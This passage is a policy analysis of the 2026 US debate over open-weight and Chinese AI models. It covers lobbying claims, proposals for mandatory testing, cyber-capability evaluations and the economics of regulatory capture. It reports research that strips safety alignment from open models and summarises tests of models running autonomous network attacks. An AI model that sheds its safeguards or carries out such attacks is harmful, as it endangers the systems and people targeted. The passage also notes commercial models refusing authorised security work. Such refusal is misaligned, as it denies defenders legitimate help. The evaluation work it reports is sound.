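Anonymous sources described both companies less favorably. One person close to the administration told Axios that leading labs or their allies had approached it every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. This is the most serious allegation because it concerns open models generally. However, it rests on one unnamed person, and "or their allies" could mean an investor or think tank acting independently. The same person warned that the options under consideration would have a chilling effect on Chinese open-source technology and the American companies that rely on it.

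The New York Times had more sources. According to The Decoder, it reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had cited national security in pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* describes an earlier Times story, which also reported that both companies were lobbying privately, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. But the August story relied partly on industry officials, some of whom may have worked for competitors, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

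The Information's account differed in its details. Its sources said the two companies were raising alarms about Chinese open-source models and also trying to ensure that the government's review framework covered American competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI. The sources also said some of those competitors wanted the reviews to focus on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were the most capable. The framework that followed was voluntary and excluded open models, so the two labs did not get what they reportedly wanted on that point.

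These outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, so their reports may not be fully independent. They agree that the two companies encouraged officials to worry about Chinese models, but differ on whether anyone asked for a ban. Warning an official who is already considering sanctions can have much the same effect as asking for them.

The rest of the case is inference from commercial interest. Cheaper Chinese models put pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices as both prepared to go public. Each had confidentially filed for an offering in June and was worth nearly $1 trillion, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the Times that the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and mostly about money. He may be right, but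 Nvidia and Replit equally have money at stake, and a financial motive to lobby is not evidence of what a company asked for.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore probably wanted action against at least some Chinese competitors and said so in private. There is much less evidence that either wanted to eliminate open-weight models generally. Sacks's accusation is plausible if "open-source competition" means Moonshot and DeepSeek, but poorly supported if it also includes Meta, Mistral and the American startups that publish weights.

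### From July's threats to November's recommendations

In August, the administration dropped the harsher options for the time being and concentrated on making American open models more competitive, according to The Decoder's summary. The outcry from technology companies was one reason. Diplomacy was probably another, because Xi was due to visit Washington in September and industry officials expected no tough measures before then. K3's poor results in the government's cyber tests probably also weakened the case for acting urgently.

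The voluntary framework finished that month did not settle whether to restrict Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that restrictions on them were "an access and procurement fight" that officials were negotiating separately.

Informal pressure continued, much as one of Axios's sources had predicted in July, describing an approach "slower and more durable" than a ban. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that Chinese companies were copying American models on a large scale. The disclosure rule that Reuters reported in November, part of a campaign to "name and shame" American users, would put the same kind of pressure on customers. A company can lawfully ignore an agency's warning, but its insurers and larger clients may still take the warning seriously.

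Congress also considered promoting American open models. On September 1 a House subcommittee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), the bill would require the Commerce Department to identify what keeps people from adopting these models and help remove those obstacles. The department would also assess models from "foreign adversaries" for security risks, censorship and weak safeguards, and publish comparisons of their cost and performance with those of American models.

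Global Times criticised the bill for "blatant double standards" because it would promote American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones. The bill would treat them differently, but it would not prohibit anyone from using either. An honest comparison could embarrass its sponsors, since American companies choose Chinese models mainly for their price and performance.

The House investigation that had begun with Airbnb and Anysphere expanded to the delivery company DoorDash in July. In their letter to DoorDash, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, the two chairmen acknowledged that companies had practical reasons to use Chinese models, such as lower costs and less dependence on a few suppliers. They said federal policy should strengthen American alternatives and apply safeguards suited to high-risk uses.

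Their report of November 20 largely followed that plan. The chairmen, Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to pay for them. The report also proposed a national effort to develop American open-weight models, and an "AI bill of materials" that would show which models a product contains, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak.

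These bans would apply only to use in particular places, so a restaurant chain could still run K3 and Moonshot could still publish its next model. But the effect could spread well beyond the government, because a company that sells software to both government and private customers may find it simpler to remove Chinese models from everything. Much would depend on whether "contract work" covered only the product sold to the government or also the contractor's other business.

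The committees spent seven months requesting documents and receiving briefings, some of them classified, but did not establish that any of the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive data. This makes it harder to justify extending the restrictions to ordinary businesses. The models could still be unsafe for a power station, where waiting for proof of harm would be foolish.

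None of the recommendations had become law by early December. Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships when Democrats take over the House in January. But restrictions on federal use may well survive the change, since Democrats co-sponsored the 2025 bill. On December 2 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that these models benefit industries across the economy, partly by lowering AI costs (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

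## Mandatory testing of all capable models, and whether it would amount to a ban

On July 27, 2026, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Anthropic posted a statement by Dario Amodei on open-weight models. Anthropic was the only leading closed lab that had not signed the July 24 industry letter, and critics such as Sacks accused it of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei answered that the company had never advocated a ban. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

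Critics replied that requiring such tests would amount to a ban. They are partly right. The tests would not affect most open-weight models, but they would probably stop developers from publishing the weights of models above some level of capability, at least until someone invents safeguards that users cannot remove.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because anyone can use them for the price of the computing power. He opposes a ban on Chinese open-weight models because it would not address either of his main fears. The greater fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to win permanent military superiority or repress its own people. A government could do that with a model it never released, so restricting which models American companies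 download would do little to prevent it.

He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may make these risks worse. But a ban on business use would miss the people he worries about, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". It would protect American AI companies from competition, and he said protecting them had never been his goal.

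He proposed three measures instead. Two target China's ability to build powerful models: stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action to deter industrial-scale distillation. He sees distillation as a way around the chip controls because it takes much less computing power than training from scratch. The third measure is to test every sufficiently capable model for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He praised industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

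A national testing law would have the same gap as a national ban. If a Chinese model failed an American test, hackers could still download it from somewhere else. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks this is possible because biological weapons threaten China too. Without China, the law would bind American open-weight developers while their main competitors kept publishing models.

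### Why one test could treat two models differently

Mike Masnick made the best-known reply two days later in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), whose headline continues "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". Masnick argued that tests would catch dangerous capabilities however a model had acquired them, so a separate crackdown on distillation would add nothing to safety and only hurt cheaper competitors. He agreed that testing is important, but warned that a legal requirement to test can turn into expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can manage.

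In his point about distillation, Masnick overlooks that Amodei opposes it to keep China behind the United States. But that reason has little to do with whether a model is safe. The law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that Anthropic's case on China "may well be correct as US policy but it is not a safety argument".

Masnick's point about cost is an empirical one, and a government could reduce the problem by paying for the tests. A more basic objection, which would remain even if testing were free, is that an open-weight model has to stay safe after anyone has modified it, whereas the developer of a closed model can keep it safe by monitoring its use and withdrawing it if necessary.

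Anthropic could sell Fable 5 to the public because strong safeguards limited users' access to the dangerous abilities the model shares with Mythos 5. An equally capable open-weight model would have no such safeguards, so a regulator could apply the same standard to both models and approve only Fable 5.

In *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (2026), the software developer Xe Iaso argued that advocating "what amounts to a ban" is advocating a ban. Scott Alexander made a more useful argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He noted that Amodei had praised only open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. If both are right, the best open models will soon not be among those Amodei considers a public good.

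How unequal the results would be depends on what the testers measure, which Amodei did not specify.

| What the testers measure | Closed model with dangerous abilities | Open-weight model with the same abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour with the developer's safeguards on | Can pass | Can pass, but users can then remove the safeguards |
| Abilities with all safeguards off | Fails | Fails |
| Risk in realistic use, including tampering | Can pass if filters and monitoring work | Fails unless its safeguards survive tampering |
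| Risk added to what people can already get | Can pass if similar models are already available | Can pass if similar models are already downloadable |

Testing models only with their safeguards on would be nearly worthless for open weights. Anthropic is unlikely to want testing only with safeguards off, since that would have kept Fable 5 from the public. A careful regulator would probably test models as people would realistically use them, and in that case the critics' objection that mandatory testing would amount to a ban on open weights holds.

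Supporters can answer that the results would differ because the risks do. That is a good defence of the rule's fairness, but it does not change the effect on a developer who is not allowed to publish. Hedlin instead concludes from the same facts that open-weight models will probably need their own safety regime.

Amodei's statement also leaves out what would happen to a model that failed. Anthropic has proposed a regulator that would screen advanced models before release, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. In June the company had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, so a model that failed would presumably not be released.

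### Exemptions, built-in safeguards and marginal risk

Exempting less capable models would spare most small developers the tests. Mishcon de Reya calls a capability threshold with such an exemption "the right structure", but adds that AI labs should not set the threshold alone.

The exemption helps less with the most capable open models, whose developers are not all large companies. Z.AI had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A law that exempted companies with low revenue, as California's SB 53 mostly does, would not cover Z.AI, but a law with a capability threshold might. A fixed capability threshold would also cover more developers each year as capable models became cheaper to train.

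Another reply is that developers could make open models safe enough to pass, but the safeguards they use now would not be enough. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), researchers removed safeguards from a 320-billion-parameter open model. It then refused between 8% and 48% of the requests in each of seven sets of harmful prompts, whereas before it had refused at least 92% in six of the sets. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites earlier research in which a closed model also lost its protections, through the developer's own fine-tuning service, but notes that removal is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public.

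Amodei therefore pointed to methods that act during training, including research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies". A simpler version is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, since a user who switches off a model's refusals cannot recover knowledge it never learned. This looks more promising for biology than for hacking, because much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming, which customers want the model to be good at. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone can make models resistant enough to tampering to meaningfully hinder misuse, so a law passed now would have to work without assuming that someone will.

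The remaining reply is to test marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. The US government took roughly this approach in 2024. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the models and act as they improved. The recommendation has held up better than the conclusion, which people still cite in favour of open weights. The conclusion concerned the models of 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 and before AI agents had broken into real companies.

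OpenAI ran one kind of marginal-risk test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks and published it after finding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models people could already use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so publishing gpt-oss added little to what was already available.

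But the best models on that test, open and closed, also came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Each developer could truthfully say that it was adding little to what the others had released, while the combined danger kept growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up in this way.

A marginal-risk test would also let the least careful developer set the standard. Once K3's weights were public, an American company could have argued that any model no more dangerous than K3 should pass. It could not have made that argument for a model better at hacking than any model already available to download. American open-weight developers could therefore match their Chinese rivals in dangerous capabilities but not surpass them, though they could still lead in translation or web design. Officials who want American open models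 to dominate might find that hard to accept.

Few developers have published the necessary measurements. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks of it without reporting a comparable evaluation. Tse and colleagues add that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with the alternatives. They would reserve the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, for open releases that exceed the best closed models. Releases would rarely need that testing while open models are behind.

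### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models seem to be months rather than years behind closed ones at hacking, which makes the threshold more urgent. The most detailed public estimate is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, such as exploiting websites and reverse-engineering software, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

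The institute also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack alone. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. Together, these results give an estimated gap of four to seven months. An earlier estimate, from internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, was six to ten months.

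CAISI reached a similar result with different tests, after downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on its own servers. It found the model's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6 and its overall ability close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks to develop working exploits. CAISI had not removed any of the model's safeguards, so these results understate how easily someone could misuse it.

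The two institutes then tested K3 together through Moonshot's hosted service, before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the best American models. Given 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

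K3 also completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to. A regulator would have to decide which of these results counts. A rule based on average scores would put K3 well below the frontier, but one based on whether a model could ever complete such an attack would cover it.

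A model that only occasionally succeeds is more worrying if it is cheap to run many times. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though V4-Pro was the weakest of these models on the simulated networks.

The simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute warned that its results do not measure capabilities in other fields, such as biology, and do not predict whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Developers of both kinds of model have released stronger ones since July.

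The gap between release dates also doesn't measure how long an attacker has to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together to run K3. A small criminal group could not do that at home, though it might rent the machines. A spy agency might not wait for an open release, since it could steal a closed model's weights or buy access through intermediaries.

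### Whether open access helps defenders

Amodei disputed the July 24 letter's claim that open weights help defenders, citing biology as an example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. Attackers have less of an advantage in software, because a programmer can sometimes fix a flaw the day a model finds it.

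Commey supposes that a developer keeps a model closed while attackers and defenders each look for a substitute. The chance that a group has found one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which that group finds substitutes. Releasing the weights gives everyone access at once, which raises each group's chance of having the capability at that time by e^(−λt). This increase is larger for the group that finds substitutes more slowly.

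For illustration, Commey sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year of restriction, about 61% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would have found a substitute. Release would therefore raise the share with access to the model or a substitute by 39 percentage points among the attackers and 50 among defenders. Among opportunistic attackers, who lack the skill or money to find a substitute, the share would rise by nearly 100 points. Whether release does more good than harm then depends on how many opportunistic attackers there are and how much damage they could do. Nobody has measured either, and Commey's rates are assumptions. In his fuller model, each of four policies, ranging from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, is best under some assumptions.

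The evidence that defenders need open models is mostly anecdotal but fairly consistent. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 when closed models refused to analyse the July attack. It did not name those models, and nobody has run a controlled comparison. Mishcon de Reya reports that commercial models regularly refuse legitimate security testing, even when the client has authorised it in writing, and that running an open model locally is the only reliable way to do it. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* similarly complains that Fable 5's restrictions push security researchers towards the open models Anthropic wants to test.

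The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, worries that volunteers who maintain open-source software will miss flaws they could otherwise find if they are left out of a special access programme, while determined attackers will get hold of a strong model somehow. Open models are at least good enough to help find flaws. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that tests by Semgrep and Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 was competitive at some kinds of flaw detection and security investigation.

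Finding a software flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone writes a fix and users install it. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that sorts flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who can fix them. The announcement gave no figures on how quickly flaws had been fixed. If repairs are the bottleneck, giving more people a model that finds flaws could help attackers more than defenders, at least at first.

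Defenders also do not always need public weights. Commey suggests that operators of critical infrastructure could keep a vetted model on their own machines without anyone publishing it, or arrange emergency access with a provider in advance. These arrangements would suit a power company or a large hosting site, but they would work less well for thousands of volunteer programmers around the world, who are hard to vet and have no security department to apply for them. Open weights are the most practical form of access for these volunteers, so a testing law that blocked the best open models would have a real drawback.

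### From prohibiting release to encouraging it

Few people openly want to ban the release of weights. Astral Codex Ten found that most AI safety organisations were quietly neutral on the question, and Alexander knew of none that had made open weights central to its campaigning. A few had proposed policies that were incompatible with open models, but they treated this as a side effect rather than the goal. The superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar proposed in September would have a similar side effect.

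Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, come closer to asking for direct limits. They want stricter conditions for more capable models, and suggest that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. Such a model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. Every verified user would also have to keep the weights secure, since one leak would make them public.

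Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes allowing any model onto the American market if it passes tests for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of human control. It argues that China could hardly object, because China already requires foreign and domestic developers to pass a government assessment before offering a model to the Chinese public. It also accuses Anthropic of trying to eliminate its Chinese open-source competitors indirectly through action on distillation, and says companies with complaints about copying should take them to the US International Trade Commission.

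Applying one rule to American and Chinese models would remove the suspicion that safety was an excuse for protectionism. But the proposal assumes officials can withdraw permission if later tests reveal a flaw. Withdrawing permission would not recall copies of open weights that people had already downloaded, so for those models the safeguard would depend almost entirely on the first test.

Export controls would leave publication legal and intervene earlier, by restricting the chips that developers need. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are scarce and physically traceable, unlike files, which anyone can copy. Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI* questions Amodei's reliance on a six-year-old paper linking computing power to capability.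 Mint accepts that the link still broadly holds but thinks computing power no longer fully explains capability.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* would use testing to get more open releases. Leading American labs want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. Under the proposal, labs would receive this protection if they promised to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. The paper reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones, and attributes part of the difference to irregular American releases.

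One advantage of the plan is that it gives closed labs a reason to publish models. The plan acknowledges that few models may qualify, because they would have to be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to release, and no threat to the labs' intellectual property. The range of suitable models may shrink further as open models become more capable. A schedule would also pressure evaluators to approve a model when its release was due.

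Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers, paid only once they deliver open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. He also suggests that closed labs sell open-weight developers the right to distil their models. Developers would not need permission to publish, but they could profit from making their models safe. The government would still need a credible test to decide who had earned the money.

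Alexander would take no action against open weights for now. He expects them to be unsustainable in the long run, but thinks that governments hate preparing for disasters and react strongly after the first small one. If criminals use open models for a series of damaging hacks, he expects governments to restrict the models even if safety advocates don't campaign for it. He thinks advocates should save their influence for the risk of an AI takeover, which might come without warning. He expects AI to make biological attacks slightly more effective before it makes them catastrophic, so that risk should come with a warning too. He concedes that the warning might never come, because such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast.

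Another weakness of his plan is that the model behind a disaster would already be on thousands of computers by the time the disaster persuaded a government to restrict open weights.

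## Whether regulation entrenches large firms: the evidence

Masnick's warning that only the largest companies could manage mandatory testing is a recent version of an old argument in economics. Amodei answered a similar charge in August 2026, writing, as Kahn reports, that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks replied that a regulator would create "long queues" of models waiting for approval. Both men were predicting what burdens regulation would impose and who would bear them, and other industries offer some evidence on both questions.

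### How a company can profit from regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. An industry with political power could ask the government for cash, but new companies would then enter to share it, so the industry does better to ask for limits on entry. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

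Stigler also tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where roads were better, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The rules benefited farmers and railways and burdened the trucking companies they applied to.

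Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now identify it with the idea. People also tend to forget that Stigler qualified his argument by saying that politics gives small companies more influence than the market does. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%. Exemptions for small AI developers follow the same pattern.

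A rule can also benefit a company by raising its competitors' costs more than its own. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive others out. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require selling at a loss, and it pays even if the rivals survive, because they produce less and the price rises. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard that the dominant company already meets.

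In their model, one dominant company sets the price and many small ones follow. If the dominant company keeps its output unchanged, a rise in the small companies' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) raises the price by

ΔP = ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × ε_s)]

Here σ is the dominant company's market share, ε measures how strongly customers react to price, and ε_s measures how strongly the small companies' output reacts to price. If σ is 0.6, ε is 1 and ε_s is 2, a rule that adds $1 to the small companies' marginal cost raises the price by about 44 cents. The dominant company gains if its own average cost rises by less than that.

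Frontier AI laws mostly impose fixed costs. A safety framework or an audit costs about the same whether a model answers a million questions or a billion. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory focused on variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost helps the dominant company mainly by leading competitors to leave the market or never enter it.

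Open weights complicate the theory further because once a developer has posted a model, any cloud company can sell access to it for little more than the price of computing power, whatever the developer spent on compliance. A rule would protect a closed lab from a free model only if it prevented or delayed the model's release, or also burdened the companies hosting it.

### A fixed cost with and without a threshold

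Suppose that complying with a law costs every developer $5 million a year. The figure is invented, as are the three companies.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Share of revenue, no threshold | Share of revenue, law applies above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed lab | $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| Mid-sized open-weight developer | $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Small developer | $50 million | 10% | 0% |

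Without a threshold, the small developer's burden relative to revenue is 400 times the large lab's. A cost of 10% of revenue could easily decide whether the small developer survives. With a threshold, it pays nothing and gains a slight advantage over the other two firms.

The threshold doesn't reduce the mid-sized developer's burden, which is still 33 times the large lab's as a share of revenue. But spending 0.83% of revenue on compliance is unlikely to put the company out of business. If compliance cost $50 million instead of $5 million, it would take more than 8% of revenue, and the company might reasonably try to stay below the threshold. Either amount would barely affect the leading labs. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, so $5 million would be less than 0.01% of it.

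### Privacy law and the market for web technology

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies collect and share personal data, took effect on May 25, 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied its effect on vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018, appearing to be users in France, and recorded which vendors each site used.

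A week after the deadline, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. The sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%, and vendors owned by Google and Facebook drove the increase. In advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, concentration rose by 25.3%.

By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, though advertising remained 6.3% more concentrated than before. The effect looks temporary, but the researchers trusted their short-run results more because the market had been growing for years and they had no clean comparison group. European regulators fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old vendors because nobody was enforcing the law. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more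 than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration increased and most vendors lost market share.

The GDPR results probably owe more to customers' caution than to fixed costs. A website that fears a fine has reason to prefer a large vendor that seems likely to comply, even if a small one complies equally well. The same thing could happen in AI. Some companies working with open weights already feared that the August 2026 framework would make customers prefer closed models that looked government-approved. An exemption for small developers would not solve this problem, and might worsen it if customers assumed exempt models were unsafe.

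### The big packers and meat inspection

People who think big companies secretly want regulation often cite large Chicago meatpackers such as Armour and Swift. Newman (2024) gives a more complicated account in *Playing the Defense*. Newman, a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, regards the American meat inspection laws of 1891 and 1906 as favours to the packers.

Even so, he finds that the packers did not start the push for the 1906 law. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had described filthy conditions in their plants, meat sales had fallen, and the Senate passed a bill that would have made packers pay for federal inspection. The packers fought the bill in the House and praised the final law after they got inspection at public expense, along with sanitary rules that also covered their smaller competitors.

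The number of meatpackers trading across state lines fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. The large packers' modern plants needed few changes, while small firms had to rebuild. The Department of Agriculture also had a limited budget for inspectors, and companies it judged too small to deserve one had to stop selling to other states.

The big packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60% in 1908 to 69% in 1919, then fell to 58% by 1929, after refrigerated trucks and grocery chains made it easier to buy from smaller packers. If the law entrenched the large companies, these changes undid that within about twenty years. Newman's figures also cannot separate the law's effect from that of the First World War, which greatly increased exports. Some of the 623 packers that disappeared from interstate trade may have kept selling within their own states.

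Libecap (1991), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, links the 1891 meat inspection law to pressure from local slaughterhouses, which were losing business to cheap refrigerated beef from Chicago, and from farmers, who feared the packers' power as buyers. Small businesses can also want regulation that hurts their larger competitors.

The shortage of inspectors is the most useful part of this history for the debate over testing AI models. If the government pays for tests, developers no longer face the fixed cost, but they compete for the testers' time. Free tests could still put smaller developers at a disadvantage if officials test models from the best-known labs first. A law could prevent this by allowing developers to release a model if it hasn't been tested by a set deadline, but the government would have to accept the risk that some of these models are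 dangerous.

### A sound programme that the packers wanted

The packers also lobbied for one of the most successful public health programmes in American history. When federal inspectors destroyed carcasses infected with tuberculosis, the packers bore the loss. According to Newman, they therefore persuaded Congress in the late 1910s to let the government find and destroy infected cattle on farms, which moved the cost to farmers and taxpayers.

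Olmstead and Rhode (2004), in *An Impossible Undertaking*, describe the US campaign to eradicate bovine tuberculosis, which began in 1917. Over the next 23 years, veterinarians carried out about 232 million tests and ordered some 3.8 million cattle destroyed, for which farmers were only partly compensated. About 5% of cattle were infected at the start; by the end, the share was below 0.5% in every county. The savings to farmers and meatpackers alone were more than ten times the cost of the campaign. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that, by the eve of the Second World War, the campaign and the spread of pasteurised milk together prevented at least 25,000 human deaths a year.

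Newman replies that home freezers and shorter journeys to slaughter would have reduced the danger without a government programme. They might have done so eventually, but private efforts had been failing. Dairies that advertised themselves as free of tuberculosis were often poorly inspected. After one test, an animal could not react to another for about six weeks, so dishonest dealers tested cattle in secret and sold the infected ones to buyers whose own tests found nothing. In a companion article, *The “Tuberculous Cattle Trust”* (2004), Olmstead and Rhode conclude that the regulations arose from real health concerns.

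The campaign did not visibly entrench the packers either, since they lost market share during the 1920s. Their motive was to avoid a loss, but the policy was still good.

Other safety rules have brought benefits but also favoured large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close. Few people would abolish drug testing to help small companies, although some would make it cheaper.

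Studies of the whole economy do not settle how common entrenchment is. *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2018) measured federal regulation in each industry from the text of the rules and found that its growth could not explain the long decline in new businesses and job turnover. *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism*, a reply from the Mercatus Center, found that more regulation was associated with fewer startups when the analysis allowed the effect to vary by industry and over time. Neither result helps much in predicting the effect of a particular AI law, because a measure of the total quantity of rules does not show whom each rule exempts.

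### What frontier AI laws might cost

No developer yet has a full year's experience of complying with an American frontier AI law, but the laws' thresholds allow a rough check on whether compliance costs could be serious.

If complying with SB 53 cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's main duties. The additional cost is probably lower for the leading labs, which published safety frameworks before the law required them, and could be higher for a company writing its first one.

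The federal FRONTIER Act would be a heavier burden for a developer with little revenue. Its middle tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company that had only just entered the tier would spend $15 million over that period, equal to 30% of its revenue but only 1.5% of its AI spending. A developer that gives its model away relies on investors' money or another business, so its spending is a better guide than its revenue to what it can afford.

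Paperwork alone is therefore unlikely to entrench anyone at the frontier. A long wait for approval could cost more than an audit, because an AI model can lose its lead within months. Stigler cites an estimate that federal reviews, including the delays they caused, made natural gas sold across state lines 5 to 6% more expensive than gas sold within a state. Delay would hurt closed labs too, but they could use a model internally or offer it to approved partners while they waited. An open-weight developer has no comparable way to make limited use of a public release.

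A refusal would be the most expensive outcome, because a developer that cannot publish its model loses most of the value of having trained it for release, whatever the test cost. Whether a law entrenches closed labs therefore depends much more on how testers treat removable safeguards than on the cost of compliance.

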